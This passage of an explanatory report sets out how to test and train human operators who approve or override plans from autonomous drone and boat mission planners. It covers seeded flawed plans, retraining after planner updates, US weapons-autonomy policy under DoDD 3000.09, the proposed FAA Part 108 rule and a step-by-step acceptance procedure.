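Evaluators should also break down the totals by type of flaw. Suppose that of the 20 flawed plans, five broke a fuel limit, five used outdated information, five did not reflect new orders and five left out a goal that nobody had given the planner. Operator 1 might catch four, three, one and none, respectively. More practice with fuel limits would then waste Operator 1's time. Operators should say what is wrong with each plan they reject, because someone who rejects route A for being too long has not noticed the radar.

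Before the test, the commander or experts who know the commander's aims have to decide which plans count as flawed, without relying on the planner's score. Even then, operators who expect one plan in five to be bad will probably check more carefully than they would on an ordinary day. Spreading a few flawed plans through long routine sessions in the simulator would give a more realistic result but take much longer.

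### Training with failures

Trainees may never see a flawed plan in ordinary practice. If one plan in 50 is flawed and each trainee reviews 40, about 45% of trainees would finish the course without seeing a flawed plan, having learned only that approving plans works.

Instructors need to add failures to the practice sessions, including flawed plans, lost links and cases where the planner finds no plan. They should also add good plans that look strange, such as sending a boat to refuel with half a tank left. Otherwise trainees may learn to reject anything unfamiliar, and so catch more flaws without getting better at telling good plans from bad ones. The final test needs different flaws from the practice sessions, or it will measure how well people remember the course.

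Students are convenient participants for experiments but a poor substitute for the people who will use the system. An early OPS-USERS experiment found that military experience doesn't guarantee a better result. Still, experienced operators bring knowledge that the planner may lack, such as how a particular enemy uses its radar. They can also bring habits from manually steered vehicles. An experienced pilot, for example, might expect the planner to skip a risky stop because a pilot would.

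Experienced operators also differ from one another. The drone crews in Schneider's study disagreed about priorities, so one veteran's approval of a system is weak evidence of how the rest of the squadron will use it. Testers should choose operators at random from the unit, because volunteers may be unusually keen, like the nine OPS-USERS collaborators.

### When an update changes the planner

Even well-trained operators can wrongly predict what the planner will do after its software changes. Suppose the harbour planner has always added 5 km to a route's score for each minute of radar exposure, so it has chosen routes like B and operators have learned that it avoids radar. An update then reduces the penalty to 1 km per minute. Route A now scores 80 + 20 = 100 and route B scores 110 + 2 = 112, so the planner chooses A.

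After the update, the software works correctly and may pass all its technical tests, but the operators' knowledge of it, which was accurate the day before, is now wrong. They would not learn this from a release note about "more efficient routes". A newcomer who still compares every route with the radar map might notice the change sooner than a veteran who stopped checking months ago.

Running the old and new versions on the same stored missions would give a better warning. If the plans differ noticeably in 14 of 200 missions, the developers can show operators those 14 situations and ask them to predict the new plans. Operators who predict the old plans need training before the update goes live. If no plans differ, retraining is probably unnecessary, though the stored missions may not cover the part that changed.

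When vehicles carry their own planning software, some may receive an update before others, and the operator then has to remember how both versions behave and which vehicles run each. Systems that take orders in plain language, like those in the Orchestrator challenge, need the same comparison whenever developers replace the language model, because the new model may interpret a familiar order differently.

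### What US weapons policy requires

*DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapon systems, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires rigorous hardware and software checks, realistic testing, and training and procedures for each system.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required the interface to be "readily understandable to trained operators". It also required traceable feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The 2023 version, as annotated by the think tank CNAS (2023), keeps this interface requirement and adds that relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. In the CNAS notes, Paul Scharre links this addition to deep learning, which is often hard to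 explain.

The 2023 directive still appeared to be in force in early December 2026, with no news reports of a replacement. Its terms remain in dispute. That July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions needed an update.

For a mission planner, the directive has two large gaps. It excludes systems that are not weapons, so it would not cover the planner for an unarmed reconnaissance drone, even if a bad route exposed the drone to the enemy. It also sets no score that operators must reach. One programme could use operators' opinions of a display as evidence that it is understandable, while another could give operators deliberately flawed strike plans and count how many they approved.

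Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the directive lists human error and faulty interaction between people and machines among the possible causes of failure. The directive does not say how to measure these risks. Officials can waive either or both of its senior reviews in cases of urgent military need (Breaking Defense, 2023). A waiver might come when new operators have had the least training.

### Civil rules for supervising many drones

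The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed a rule, Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. It was still not final on 8 December 2026. The FAA had missed Congress's deadline for the rule the day before, according to Ryan (2026), *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says that riskier operations would need an operating certificate, and it describes two jobs at companies that hold one. An operations supervisor is responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators oversee the drones and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the FAA's reasoning, which is that the industry increasingly relies on technology instead of human intervention. People who rarely intervene get little practice at it, which is a reason to test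 intervention more carefully.

The proposal sets no single limit on the number of drones per person. According to Nilsson's *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (2025), a company could assign a coordinator only as many drones as that person can manage safely in both normal and emergency conditions, as judged by FAA-approved standards. Some permits also limit the size of a company's fleet. An operation with a handful of simultaneous flights today could grow to 100 or 200 drones, according to AIN's *Drone Industry Faces Talent Crunch* (2026), but several coordinators could share that total. Under more restrictive permits, the proposal would allow only one drone per supervisor, according to Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*.

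Coordinators would mostly have to intervene through the automation. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported objections from industry groups that the proposal effectively rules out flying a drone by hand. A coordinator who can't take the controls has to predict how the software will respond to a high-level command in order to make corrections safely.

The proposal requires training, but the standards body ASTM says in its *New Specification for Training and the Development of Training Manuals* that the proposed knowledge areas are not clear enough to verify that a company complies. ASTM plans its own guidance, with a grading rubric. Testing coordinators on regulations and equipment limits would still not show whether they can recognise a flawed plan.

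"Manage safely" also needs a measure. Workload ratings are one obvious choice, and the human-factors part of a drone test report by Anzen includes them alongside observations of the crew. But if a coordinator reports the same workload with 20 drones as with 10, the automation may be working as intended, or the coordinator may have stopped checking half the fleet. Seeding faults at each fleet size would help distinguish the two.

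### An acceptance procedure

1. Before testing, have the commander define what makes a plan flawed, and set the pass marks. Choose operators at random from those who will use the system.
2. To test goal setting, give each operator a set of orders to enter and ask what plan they expect. If the operator expects route B and the planner produces route A, check whether the operator notices the difference and can find the missing goal.
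3. To test approval, mix flawed plans with good ones, some of which look odd, and use realistic time limits. Record the operator's first judgement, final decision and reasons. Report the rates for flawed and good plans separately.
4. To test overrides, freeze a mission after something has gone wrong and ask the operator what is happening and why. Then let the operator correct the plan and predict what the planner will do next. The operator passes only if the vehicles do what the operator intended and the rejected plan doesn't come back. Cut the link in at least one run, to see whether the operator realises that a correction has not arrived.
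5. Collect ratings of workload and satisfaction to find problems with the design, but don't let a high rating make up for a failed test.
6. Repeat the relevant tests after an update that changes the planner's behaviour, or after an operator has been away for a long time. If most operators miss the same flaw, fix the display or the planner before sending them for more training.
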